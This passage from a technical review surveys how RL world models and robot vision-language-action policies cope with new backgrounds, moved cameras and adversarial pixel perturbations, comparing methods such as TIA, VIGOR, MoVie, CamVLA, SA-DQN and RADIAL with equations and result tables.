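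With driving videos in the background, TIA outperformed Dreamer, DBC and DeepMDP on all three tasks in Fu and colleagues' main results, including running with the walker. The network that predicted rewards from s⁻ was about as inaccurate as always guessing the average reward, so the separation seems to have worked as intended.

TIA is sensitive to how its losses are weighted, though, and the best weights differed from one control task to another. If the distractor model takes over reconstructing the image, the task model no longer captures the agent's body. This is most likely early in training, when rewards are too rare and noisy to show which parts of the image matter. TIA also relies on correlation with reward, so it would probably keep a misleading feature such as the timer in *Sonic*.

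Denoised MDPs, a method from 2022, also uses what the agent can control to filter information. As Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, it sorts information into four types by whether the agent can control it and whether it is related to reward, and treats only information that meets both conditions as useful. Suppose a lamp behind the walker turns green at random, and the agent receives a bonus each time. TIA would tend to keep the lamp because it is related to reward, but a policy can safely ignore it because no action affects it.

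Sun and colleagues report that Denoised MDPs successfully separated relevant from irrelevant content, but its performance with distractors was moderate and more variable. They were comparing it with their own method, HRSSM, so the comparison is not independent.

HRSSM builds on DreamerV3 but replaces image reconstruction with an objective based on bisimulation. Its two branches share one representation of the past, so it takes less compute to run than TIA's two separate models. It came second to VIBES in the comparison by Freed and colleagues, where distractors were present in training.

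*Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and Fox, 2024) introduces Segmentation Dreamer, which still learns by reconstruction but masks everything irrelevant out of the target image. The model still receives the full image as input. If the agent's body covers 5% of the picture, the model no longer has to reproduce what appears in the other 95%. A simulator can supply exact masks, and general-purpose segmentation models can supply approximate ones.

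This approach assumes that someone can specify in advance which parts of the image matter. If the mask omitted the ball in a ball-catching task, the reconstruction loss wouldn't train the model to represent the ball. But unlike MaDi's mask, this one changes only the training target, so a poor mask can't remove anything from the agent's observations at test time.

All four methods learn from the distractors they see in training so, as with bisimulation methods, there is no guarantee that they will handle a background that first appears at test time. Fu and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in TIA. Agents trained with some natural videos handled others easily, but agents trained with random noise did worse when tested with natural videos.

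### Dr. G: contrastive learning on real and predicted states

Dr. G was an early attempt to make a world model robust in zero-shot tests. Ha, Kim and Kim (2025) describe it in *Dream to Generalize*, a paper first presented at a conference in 2023. It keeps Dreamer's recurrent model and its actor-critic training but replaces image reconstruction with three other objectives:

- A contrastive loss matches a slightly shifted image to a version of the same image with a photograph blended in.
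- A second contrastive loss matches the state that the world model predicts to the representation of the actual image, with photographs blended in throughout.
- An inverse-dynamics loss trains the model to infer the action taken between two successive predicted states.

Ha and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 steps in clean scenes and tested them on videos. The averages over their six tasks are:

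| Method | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 60 | 52 |
| DreamerPro | 68 | 63 |
| SODA | 493 | 244 |
| Dr. G | 560 | 509 |

Dr. G lost 9% of its score between the easy and hard videos, while SODA lost half. Without the second contrastive loss, Dr. G performed very poorly, because little else trained its predictions after reconstruction was removed. However, the results come from only three seeds, and the test videos again resemble the photographs used in training.

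DreamerPro's results show how much it matters whether distractors are present during training. On the walker's running task, Ha and colleagues measured scores of 84 with easy videos and 44 with hard ones, while Deng and colleagues reported 394 after training with video backgrounds. Ha and colleagues trained for half as many steps, which may account for part of the difference.

### How VIGOR works

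VIGOR adds protection at both points where TD-MPC2 can go wrong, the encoder and the predictions. To train its dynamics model d, ordinary TD-MPC2 encodes an observation o with the encoder φ, predicts the next representation and compares it with the actual one:

loss = ‖ d(φ(oₜ), aₜ) − sg(φ(oₜ₊₁)) ‖².

Here sg means that the program treats the value as a fixed target. VIGOR changes this procedure in three steps.

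First, it randomly splits each training batch in half. It applies the usual small shift to every image, then blends a photograph at half strength into the images in one half. The encoder processes both halves together, producing a mixed set of representations zᵐ.

Second, the dynamics model starts from zᵐ and predicts several steps ahead:

ẑₜ = zₜᵐ, ẑₜ₊ₕ = d(ẑₜ₊ₕ₋₁, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁).

The dynamics-consistency loss compares each prediction with the representation zʷ of the weakly augmented image for that step:

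L_DC = ‖ ẑₜ₊ₕ − sg(zʷₜ₊ₕ) ‖².

Each prediction step counts half as much in the loss as the one before. Half of the predictions start from an image with a photograph laid over it, but all of the targets come from images without one. Suppose representations have two components, the target is (1, 0), and the prediction from the altered image is (0.8, 0.3). The loss is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13, and training moves the prediction towards the target. The model learns to correct for the photograph's effect as it predicts, so the error shrinks with each step.

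Third, an encoder loss compares the two versions of the same frame directly:

L_ES = ‖ zʷˢ/‖zʷˢ‖ − sg(zʷ)/‖zʷ‖ ‖²,

where zʷˢ is the representation of the version with the photograph. This is SODA's loss without its extra networks, so it applies to the same representation that the planner receives. *VIGOR* gives it a different purpose, which is to keep the encoder stable while the dynamics loss pulls on it.

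None of this changes how the agent plans at test time, but it does make training slower. Over the first 24 hours of training on the same type of graphics card, VIGOR's normalized score in clean scenes averaged 0.17 below TD-MPC2's, mainly because loading and blending photographs takes time.

### Nine methods and seven kinds of change

*VIGOR* compares nine methods on six control-suite tasks and four tasks in Robosuite, a robot-arm simulator. All agents trained in clean scenes, with ten seeds per method. The seven kinds of change in the control suite are body colour, background colour, background video, camera position, light position, light colour and a moving light, each at two levels of difficulty. Robosuite combines such changes in preset scenes at three levels. The table gives mean returns in the altered scenes:

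| Method | World model | Control suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | no | 626 | 41 |
| SVEA | no | 726 | 83 |
| SRM | no | 752 | 92 |
| SimGRL | no | 710 | 40 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 599 | 40 |
| DreamerV3 | yes | 635 | 64 |
| HRSSM | yes | 663 | 45 |
| Dr. G | yes | 624 | 54 |
| VIGOR | yes | 778 | 132 |

The scores only weakly support the idea that world models are inherently more fragile. DrQ-v2, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, which have no special protection against new backgrounds, have control-suite averages within 36 points of one another. TD-MPC2 does worst, as expected from the argument about planning, but it trails DrQ-v2 by only 27 points. HRSSM, which did well when distractors were present in training, is only 28 points ahead of DreamerV3 here.

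VIGOR has a small but consistent lead on the control suite. Its average is the highest of the nine methods on all six tasks, although it beats SRM by only 0.3 points at swinging up a pole. The average also depends on which changes are tested, and three of the seven concern lighting while only one uses video backgrounds. SimGRL did best on the hard videos. VIGOR's camera changes are small shifts of position, and in a separate test with rotated cameras, none of the nine methods kept reliable control.

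On Robosuite, VIGOR's mean is 44% higher than SRM's, but its lead is less certain than the mean suggests. The interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results, is 59 for VIGOR and 51 for SRM, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Much of VIGOR's advantage comes from its best results. It returned 333 for putting a peg in a hole, 144 for opening a door, 35 for lifting and 16 for fitting a nut. The peg score also overstates VIGOR's skill, because TD-MPC2 earned 157 on that task while scoring between 1 and 2 on the other three.

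Many of the other agents had also learned little in the clean Robosuite scenes. *VIGOR* counts how many episodes each method needed to reach a quarter of TD-MPC2's final training return, up to a limit of 2,000. VIGOR needed 655 on average, SRM 1,240 and Dr. G 1,685, while HRSSM never reached that level. A low score in an altered scene is weak evidence about visual robustness if the agent could not do the task in the original scene. TD-MPC2 is a clearer case of failed generalization, because it learned quickly in the clean scenes but had an average score of only 1 on the door-opening task after the changes.

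#### How fair is the comparison?

VIGOR ran all the baselines itself, which let it use one protocol throughout but makes its results depend on how well it reproduced each baseline. Dr. G's door-opening score is the main reason for doubt. Ha and colleagues reported 465 in their easy scenes and 381 in their hard ones, whereas the rerun averaged 13 over three levels. Even if the original agents had scored zero at the third level, their average would have been 282.

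The two papers do not use identical scenes or training schedules, so their scores need not match. But a gap this large suggests that Dr. G failed to learn the task in most of the new runs. The gap also seems hard to reconcile with one of *VIGOR*'s stated rules, which excludes baselines whose reproduced scores differ greatly from the originals without explanation.

Four of the eight baselines were also not designed for zero-shot tests. DrQ-v2, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 are general-purpose methods, and HRSSM belongs to a group that usually needs distractors in training or a chance to adapt afterwards. These four are useful reference points, but beating them is not strong evidence for a zero-shot method. The most comparable baselines are SVEA, SRM, SimGRL and Dr. G. The comparison leaves out SGQN, MaDi and PIE-G, which all did much better than SVEA on hard videos in earlier studies.

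### Which parts of VIGOR matter

The ablations, which remove or replace one part at a time, use two tasks from each benchmark. The control suite tasks are swinging up a pole and reaching, and the Robosuite tasks are opening a door and inserting a peg.

| Version | Control suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Full VIGOR | 823 | 238 |
| Weak augmentation only | 690 | 113 |
| Strong augmentation only | 399 | 149 |
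| Both augmentations on every image | 516 | 189 |
| No dynamics-consistency loss | 734 | 111 |
| No encoder loss | 770 | 211 |
| Neither loss | 627 | 79 |

Strongly augmenting every image halved the control-suite score. VIGOR avoids this by splitting the batch between weakly and strongly augmented images, much as SVEA mixes clean and augmented ones. An even split worked best on both benchmarks. Among uneven splits, a larger share of weakly augmented images worked better in the control suite, while a larger share of strongly augmented ones worked better in Robosuite.

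The dynamics-consistency loss matters more than the encoder loss, especially in Robosuite, where removing it cut the score by more than half. This fits the claim that errors grow during prediction but doesn't prove it, because the loss also trains the encoder. The version with neither loss has exactly the same averages as plain TD-MPC2 on these tasks, so it apparently has no augmentation either. The ablations therefore don't show how much strong augmentation would achieve without the new losses.

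*VIGOR* reduces the predictions to two-dimensional plots to show that they stay consistent. In walking scenes with new colours or videos, VIGOR's predictions stay close to those from the clean scene, while those of TD-MPC2 and Dr. G scatter. Such plots can distort distances, so measuring the error after each predicted step would be a more direct test. VIGOR also learned successfully when it planned five or ten steps ahead instead of three, but these results come from training in clean scenes, so they don't show whether longer plans magnify the errors that a new background causes.

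*VIGOR* also describes its robustness as "augmentation-agnostic" because agents trained with random convolution or spectrum masking still generalized well overall, but its more detailed results do not fully support this. With random convolution, VIGOR remained competitive on colour changes, but its performance fell sharply on video backgrounds. SVEA showed the same pattern, so VIGOR's new losses have not removed the need to choose an augmentation that resembles the changes the agent is likely to face.

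### VIGOR with DreamerV3

A second version of VIGOR uses DreamerV3, which represents its state as a probability distribution. At each step, DreamerV3 makes a prediction p from the past and then a revised estimate q that takes the new image into account. It normally trains the two to agree by reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. VIGOR instead trains both to match the estimate qʷ from weakly augmented images:

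L_DC = KL( sg(qʷ) ‖ pᵐ ) + 0.1 · KL( qᵐ ‖ sg(qʷ) ).

Here pᵐ and qᵐ come from the mixed batch. The encoder loss is the same as before. DreamerV3 also keeps its image reconstruction, but the target is always the weakly augmented image. When the input has a photograph over it, the model has to reproduce the scene without the photograph, so reconstruction rewards it for discarding a distractor, as in Segmentation Dreamer.

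VIGOR raised DreamerV3's average score from 635 to 768 on the control suite and from 64 to 98 on Robosuite. On walking, the DreamerV3 version scored 928, compared with 811 for the TD-MPC2 version, and it did best of all the methods on five of the six control-suite tasks. Its overall average is slightly lower than the TD-MPC2 version's because it scored only 458 at spinning an object, a task on which plain DreamerV3 also did badly.

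The Robosuite gain was less general. Door opening improved from 35 to 175 and nut fitting from 3 to 13, but lifting fell from 24 to 13 and peg insertion hardly changed. The additional training objectives also lowered the final return in clean scenes on door opening and the cheetah running task. The TD-MPC2 version mostly avoided this drop.

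## Which remedies work when the camera moves?

Most remedies for new backgrounds do not help with a rotated camera. The methods that have raised scores adapt the encoder after deployment, redraw each image from the original viewpoint, or train the policy on many viewpoints. A moved camera is also a visual shift, since the physics and rewards stay the same, but it changes the image differently than a new background does.

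Changing the wall behind the walker leaves its legs at the same pixels, but moving the camera shifts everything in the image and may hide one leg behind the other. Moving the camera also changes which motor command moves a limb in a given direction across the image.

### A camera turned by 90 degrees

Suppose a camera looks straight down at a robot gripper on a table. The robot's x axis points right in the image, and its y axis points up. The target lies 10 cm to the right of the gripper. The policy has learned to move towards the target's position in the image, so it commands a movement of (10, 0) cm and the gripper reaches the target.

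Now suppose someone rotates the camera 90 degrees anticlockwise about its line of sight. The target appears below the gripper, at (0, −10), so the policy moves the gripper 10 cm in the −y direction, leaving it 14 cm from the target. The correct rule for this camera maps an image displacement (x, y) to the command (−y, x), which converts (0, −10) back into (10, 0).

Smaller turns do less harm because the policy can correct itself after each move. If the camera turns by an angle θ and the policy always tries to cover the whole distance at once, each move multiplies the remaining distance by

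2 · sin(θ/2).

This factor is 0.26 at 15 degrees, 1 at 60 degrees and 1.41 at 90 degrees. A few corrections therefore bring the gripper close to the target after a 15-degree turn, but after a 90-degree turn every move takes it further away.

### Why editing the training images falls short

Blending a photograph into the image doesn't move the gripper or the target. A target on the right is still paired with a movement to the right, so the network is never trained on images where the target is below the gripper and the same movement is correct.

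Rotating the training images reproduces the view from a camera that has turned about its own line of sight. But if training includes every rotation, a target that appears below the gripper could require a movement in any direction. The policy can choose correctly only if something else in the image, such as the base of the arm, shows how the camera has turned.

No rotation or shift of the whole image can reproduce a sideways camera movement. In a simple camera model, an object moves across the image by

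focal length × camera movement / distance.

When a camera with a focal length of 100 pixels moves 10 cm, an object 1 metre away moves 10 pixels in the image and a wall 2 metres away moves 5. Shifting the image moves both by the same amount and cannot reveal surfaces that the original camera did not capture.

In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) moved the camera in a simulated robot-arm benchmark, then warped each image back towards the training viewpoint as if everything lay on the table's surface. Treating the scene as flat in this way lowered the robot's success rate from 49.0% without any correction to 31.7%. A correction that used the true depth of each pixel raised it to 81.1%.

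### VIGOR's test with rotated cameras

The rotation test in *VIGOR* changes the camera's horizontal angle, vertical angle and roll, each by up to 27 degrees at the easy level and 72 degrees at the hard level. In one version, the program picks a view at the start of each episode and keeps it. In the other, the camera also drifts during the episode. None of the agents had trained on rotated views.

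All nine methods scored much lower, and the paper calls the problem an open challenge. VIGOR's overlaid photographs leave the body in the same place, so they don't train the model on new viewpoints. The result is consistent with the Distracting Control Suite, where the best agents' scores fell by half when the camera angle varied by up to 18 degrees.

Some of the loss is unavoidable, because certain rotations move the cart and pole out of the frame. Each level also mixes small and large angles, so the test does not show the angle at which control begins to fail.

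### Adapting after deployment

An agent usually cannot measure its reward after deployment, but it still knows which actions it took and what it saw next. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) introduces PAD, a method that uses this information to keep training the encoder. PAD adds a network that predicts the action taken between two successive images. During training, the encoder learns from both this task and the reward. After deployment, PAD makes one update per time step using only the action-prediction task, and leaves the part that chooses actions unchanged.

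PAD needs no rewards and no images collected in advance, but the agent must have trained on the extra task from the beginning. In recoloured walking scenes, it raised the score from 406 to 468, a gain of 15%. In episodes ten times as long, the encoder had more time to adapt and the gain grew to 44%, from 3,830 to 5,505. An agent trained on 100 random colour schemes scored 594 in episodes of normal length, higher than PAD. The simulated tests covered colours, videos, extra objects, textures and lighting, but not moved cameras.

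Yang, Ze and Xu (2023), in *MoVie*, designed a method specifically for new viewpoints. It works on a world model that has already finished training, such as TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2. MoVie freezes the dynamics model d and updates the encoder h to reduce the prediction error

‖ d(h(oₜ), aₜ) − h(oₜ₊₁) ‖.

In the gripper example, the robot commands a movement in the x direction. The frozen model predicts a representation of the gripper further to the right, but the turned camera shows it moving down. The prediction error carries information about the rotation, even though the agent receives no reward.

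MoVie helps the encoder correct the view by inserting two spatial transformers, one before and one after the first convolutional layer. Each predicts six numbers that define how to shift, rotate, stretch and skew its input, then resamples the input accordingly. This can undo the 90-degree turn exactly, but can only approximately correct for a camera that has moved sideways.

Freezing the dynamics model helps keep the encoder from giving every image the same representation, a collapse that SODA also has to avoid. When Yang and colleagues trained the dynamics model along with the encoder, the average return over four camera changes fell from 960 to 553 for catching a ball and from 747 to 211 for spinning an object.

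The table compares unadapted agents with MoVie. The control-suite figures are mean returns over 11 tasks, and the others are success rates for a robot arm (four tasks) and a robot hand (three tasks).

| Camera change | Control suite | Robot arm | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fixed position | 396 → 623 | 16% → 46% | 8% → 34% |
| Moving along a path | 606 → 674 | 20% → 42% | 15% → 45% |
| Shaking | 442 → 558 | 42% → 45% | 30% → 63% |
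| Wider or narrower field of view | 527 → 771 | 34% → 75% | 31% → 68% |

The averages don't show some failures. With the camera in a new fixed position, the walker's score rose from 249 to 513, but the standard deviation over three runs was 404, so adaptation probably failed in at least one of them. The score for running fell from 127 to 94. When PAD's action prediction replaced MoVie's objective, agents averaged 427 on the control suite, below the 493 of agents that did not adapt.

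MoVie adapts over 20 episodes without rewards. It keeps a buffer of 256 observations, makes 32 updates at every time step, and takes about an hour per run on one graphics card. The reported scores average all 20 episodes, including the early ones in which the encoder has barely adapted. Those early episodes could be dangerous on a real robot, because the arm would be moving before the encoder had adapted to the new view. Yang and colleagues did not test MoVie on a real robot.

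### Robot policies trained by imitation

Most of the recent evidence on moved cameras comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large networks, pretrained on images and text, that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They learn mainly by imitating demonstrations rather than by trial and error. A moved camera creates the same geometric problem for VLAs as for reinforcement learning agents, but VLA success rates are a poor guide to how badly a reinforcement learning agent would do. Such an agent usually trains on far less varied images but gets more practice recovering from its own mistakes.

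*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs on simulated table-top tasks, changing one aspect of the scene at a time. The table gives success rates for six of the models and the average for all ten.

| Model | Original scene | Camera moved | Lighting changed | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
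| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 92.5% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| π₀-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 73.0% | 67.7% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 87.9% | 90.4% |
| Average of all ten | 90.6% | 28.5% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

Of these three changes, moving the camera hurt performance the most for each of the ten models, including RIPT-VLA, whose training adds reinforcement learning to imitation. By contrast, agents trained in clean scenes in the Distracting Control Suite struggled most with new backgrounds. One possible reason is that VLAs have seen many surfaces and rooms in pretraining, while their demonstrations for a particular benchmark come from fixed cameras. The two benchmarks also scale their changes differently, so the comparison is rough.

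Many robots also have a wrist camera, but LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera. Removing the wrist camera lowers OpenVLA-OFT's success rate after a camera move from 59.7% to 16.8%, but doesn't change its success rate with new backgrounds. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external camera's image with a black frame, models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. A good score after a camera move can therefore mean that the policy relies on the wrist camera, which the benchmark doesn't move.

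### Three repairs from 2026

AnyCamVLA leaves the policy unchanged and uses a separate network to generate the training camera's view from the new camera's images. With the outside camera in unseen positions, this raised the success rate of π₀.₅, a successor to π₀, from 69.9% to 94.5%. Retraining the policy on demonstrations rendered from many viewpoints achieved 87.2%. When the wrist camera moved, AnyCamVLA raised the success rate on long tasks from 28.6% to 88.6%.

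The method needs the position and lens settings of both the old and the new camera, and redrawing adds about 30 milliseconds per frame. For the simulated tests, Heo and colleagues had to retrain the redrawing network on images of 491 simulated scenes. Without this step, success on the long tasks was 33.2%, worse than with no correction. The method can also fail when large parts of the scene are hidden or when a single camera is far from the old viewpoint. Since it changes only the images, it should in principle work for reinforcement learning agents, but Heo and colleagues tested it only on VLAs.

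Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, avoid the need to know the camera's position at deployment. Their method, CamVLA, predicts two things from the image: the movement as the camera would see it, and the rotation R between the camera and the robot. It then computes

movement for the robot = R · movement seen by the camera.

In the gripper example, the predicted movement is (0, −10), and R turns it into (10, 0). CamVLA needs training demonstrations from many viewpoints, with the true camera position recorded for each. In simulation, it was trained on 13 viewpoints spaced 15 degrees apart and tested on angles in between. Its success rate was 51.4%, compared with 33.2% for π₀ trained on the same views. With training views 45 degrees apart, CamVLA's success rate fell to 21.2%, and giving it the true camera rotation raised this only to 26.3%. Most of the decline must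 therefore come from unfamiliar images rather than errors in R.

On a real arm with the camera moved by 15 degrees, CamVLA succeeded in 29.3% of trials and π₀ in 16.0%. CamVLA also did better before the camera moved (79.0% against 63.3%), so only part of its advantage after the move comes from robustness to the new view.

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, train on pairs of images that show the same moment from two cameras. Their policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into an action. For both images, it learns to produce the demonstrated action, and an extra loss penalizes any difference between the two refinement steps, v and v′:

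loss = imitation loss + 0.1 · ‖v′ − v‖².

Like SVEA, this method trains on pairs of images, but the second image is a true view of the same moment from another camera position, which editing the first image could not provide. An extra loss compares the two views. In the LIBERO-Plus camera test, adding this loss raised success from 79.8% to 87.2% with the same training data, but success fell to 25.8% when the loss compared images from different moments. On a real robot with cameras in new positions, success rose from 53.3% to 74.4%. The method needs synchronized cameras or a simulator that can redraw a saved state, so most existing single-camera recordings are unsuitable.

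| Method | Extra training data | Needed at deployment | Wrist camera | Success from new viewpoints in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyCamVLA | Multi-view images, no new demonstrations | Old and new camera positions | Used | 69.9% → 94.5% |
| CamVLA | Demonstrations from many known viewpoints | One image | Excluded | 33.2% → 51.4% |
| Cross-view consistency | Paired images of the same moment | One image | Masked | 79.8% → 87.2% |

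The results in the last column cannot be used to rank the methods, because the tasks, camera changes and starting policies all differ. Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues removed the wrist camera so that the policy could not rely on an unchanged view, which makes their tests harder. Huang and colleagues warn that their scores are not comparable with standard LIBERO-Plus results. But in both studies the training cameras covered the same range of positions as the test cameras, which makes the tests easier.

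They therefore repeated the experiment with part of that range missing from training. The extra loss still helped when the camera moved further around the scene, moved further away, or turned further than in training. It did not help when the camera was raised higher than in training. After training on views raised by 8 degrees, policies with the extra loss did worse at 15 degrees than policies without it.

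## Do adversarially trained agents cope with natural changes?

Adversarial training protects agents against changes of a few grey levels per pixel, computed to do the most harm. Experiments so far give little evidence that it also protects them against natural changes, such as a brighter image or a slight rotation. One study concludes that adversarial training makes agents more fragile than ordinary training does, but its results only partly support this.

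### Tiny changes that ruin a policy

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, attacked a *Pong*-playing DQN agent trained without a robustness term. Changing each pixel by at most one grey level out of 255 lowered the agent's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest.

The attack, called projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the agent's network to work out which pixels to brighten and which to darken. It adjusts the image in ten small steps, and after each step it moves any pixel that has changed too much back within the limit.

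The limit defines the epsilon-ball around an image s:

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i }.

With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, ε = 1/255 lets each pixel change independently by up to one grey level. A pixel at level 100, for example, can become 99 or 101. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 pixels. Even if pixels take only whole grey levels, its ball contains about 10^3,366 images, too many for any program to check one at a time.

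The attack changes the agent's observations but not the game. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed policy and a fixed attack therefore form a single policy, much as a policy and a renderer form the induced state policy. In this sense, an attack is a visual shift computed against a particular agent, while a natural change is the same for every agent.

Resistance to attack does not by itself make a policy good. Zhang and colleagues construct a task with three states in which the attacker can show the agent any state. The best ordinary policy has a value of 100 without the attack and 0 with it. A policy that chooses actions at random doesn't use the observation, so its value is 50 in both cases.

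### SA-DQN: penalizing the worst image in the ball

Attacking the agent during training worked badly as a defence. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training frames, the agent scored only 10 in ordinary *Pong* and still scored −21 under attack. Strong augmentation caused similar problems for DrQ.

SA-DQN, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, keeps the usual DQN loss on clean images and adds a penalty. Let a* be the action with the highest Q-value for the clean image s. The penalty is

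max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c },

where c is a small positive number. The inner part finds the image in the ball that most favours some other action over a*.

Suppose the clean Q-values in *Pong* are 2.0 for "up" and 1.7 for "down", but the perturbation ball contains an image for which they are 1.8 and 1.9, so the agent would move down. The penalty is the difference, 0.1, and training reduces it by raising the value of "up" relative to "down". Once "up" leads by at least c for every image in the perturbation ball, the penalty stays at −c and has no further effect.

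The worst image is hard to find, and a PGD search may miss it. Convex relaxation instead replaces the network's calculations with simpler ones that are guaranteed to overestimate the penalty. If training makes this overestimate negative, no image in the ball can change the action.

Zhang and colleagues motivate the penalty with a bound. The most that an attack can cost is

α · (largest change in the action probabilities), with α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest reward).

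For γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, α is 19,802, although no return can exceed 100. A DQN agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so its action probabilities either stay the same or change completely. The bound is therefore 0 if no action changes in any state, and too large to be useful otherwise. It gives a reason to keep actions fixed, but it does not show how much a few changed actions would reduce the return.

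### RADIAL: keeping the ranges of Q-values apart

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces RADIAL, a method that calculates a range for each Q-value instead of looking for a single worst image. It uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the smallest and largest possible values through the network one layer at a time.

A neuron that multiplies two pixels, 0.5 and 0.2, by weights of 3 and −2 and adds the results has a value of 1.1. If each pixel can change by up to 1/255, or about 0.004, the largest possible value is 3 · 0.504 − 2 · 0.196 = 1.12 and the smallest is 1.08. These limits become the input range for the next layer, and the same calculation repeats layer by layer up to the Q-values.

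The method is fast, but its bounds are loose because it treats the neurons in a layer as if they varied independently. For example, if two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 1 and 2, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1.

RADIAL's total loss is

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (adversarial loss),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. For the action a that the agent took and each other action y, the adversarial loss adds

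D · max(0, Q_upper(y) − Q_lower(a) + D/2), with D = max(0, Q(a) − Q(y)).

Q_upper and Q_lower are the ends of the ranges, and D is how much worse action y is than action a on the clean image. The second factor measures how far the two ranges overlap, plus a safety margin of D/2. Multiplying by D gives an overlap more weight when y is a much worse choice than a.

If "up" has a Q-value of 2.0 and "down" 1.7, with ranges that extend 0.2 either way, the loss is 0.3 · (1.9 − 1.8 + 0.15) = 0.075. If "down" has a Q-value of 1.98 instead, the ranges overlap much more, but the loss is only 0.02 · (2.18 − 1.8 + 0.01) ≈ 0.008, so training does little to separate two actions that are about equally good.

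### What a certificate guarantees

If the lowest possible Q-value of the chosen action is above the highest possible Q-value of every other action, the agent has a certificate for that frame. The certificate guarantees that the agent would choose the same action for every image in the ball around the frame, including images produced by attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but it does not guarantee that the action is a good one.

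If every frame of an episode has a certificate, the agent's whole score is guaranteed. The attack cannot change the first action, so the game moves to the same second state as before, where the agent has another certificate, and so on to the end. If one certificate is missing, the guarantee fails, because a different action can lead to states whose frames nobody checked. Zhang and colleagues could guarantee the whole score in *Pong* this way, but they consider a guaranteed reward impossible for most tasks.

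Oikarinen and colleagues compared the methods under PGD attacks of different sizes. They trained the robust agents for ε = 1/255. The last column shows the share of actions certified at that radius.

| Game | Agent | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 5/255 | Actions with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BankHeist* | DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,130 | 98% |
| | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,183 | 98% |
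| *Pong* | DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | −20 | 100% |
| | RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 89% |
| *RoadRunner* | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 3,350 | 60% |
| | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 | 99% |

Both methods work very well against the changes used in training, and they reduce performance only slightly in ordinary play. But certificates at one radius are a poor guide to behaviour at a larger one. In *Pong*, SA-DQN had a certificate for every action at 1/255 but lost almost every point at 5/255, while RADIAL had fewer certificates and won every point at both radii.

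An agent can also withstand attacks without certificates. When Zhang and colleagues trained SA-DQN with PGD instead of convex relaxation, the agent had no certificates but still scored 21 in *Pong* under attack.

#### A new wall is 128 times too far away

If the wall behind an agent changes from grey level 64 to 192, each wall pixel changes by 128 levels, which is 128 times the radius of a ball with ε = 1/255. Changing a single pixel by two levels is enough to put an image outside this ball. The new image is therefore outside the ball at every step of the episode, so no certificate applies to any action the agent takes, and errors can build up as they do for any other agent.

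Moving the picture has the same effect. If a white figure on a black background shifts by one pixel, the pixels along its edge change by up to 255 levels, although the image looks the same to a person.

Training with a larger ball can't solve this. With ε = 128/255, the pixel-by-pixel average of any two frames from the game lies in both frames' balls, because it differs from each frame by at most 127.5 levels. If the agent should move up in one frame and down in the other, it cannot have a certificate for both, because it would have to move both up and down when it receives the average image. An agent with a certificate for every frame would therefore have to take the same action all the time. More generally, two frames that require different actions can both have certificates only if at least one pixel differs between them by more than 2ε.

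The ball lets every pixel change by up to the same amount, including those on the objects that matter. A more suitable set would let the wall vary but not the body, or would contain only uniform changes of brightness, which form a single line through the space of images. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest extending RADIAL to changes such as rotation and brightness as future work. They list the restriction to small pixel changes as an important limitation and warn that words like "robustness" can mislead people outside the field.

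### Six natural changes to two games

Outside the ball, only experiments can show how the agents behave. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, made simple changes to the images of Atari games:

- brightness and contrast: multiply every pixel by α and add β;
- blur: replace each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood;
- rotation by a few degrees;
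- a shift of one or two pixels;
- a change of perspective that moves the corners of the image by at most one to three pixels;
- artifacts of the kind that image compression produces.

The measure is the normalized impact,

I = (clean score − altered score) / (clean score − lowest possible score).

An impact of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the worst possible score. An agent whose *Pong* score falls from 21 to −19.4 has an impact of 40.4/42, or 0.96. All results are averages over ten runs.

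Korkmaz first tested standard agents on five games, comparing the six changes with a strong computed attack. The simple changes did about as much damage or more. Rotating *BankHeist* by 1.4 degrees reduced the agent's score to 2. In 27 of the 30 comparisons, the simple change also altered the image less than the attack did, as measured by a visual similarity metric that approximates human judgement.

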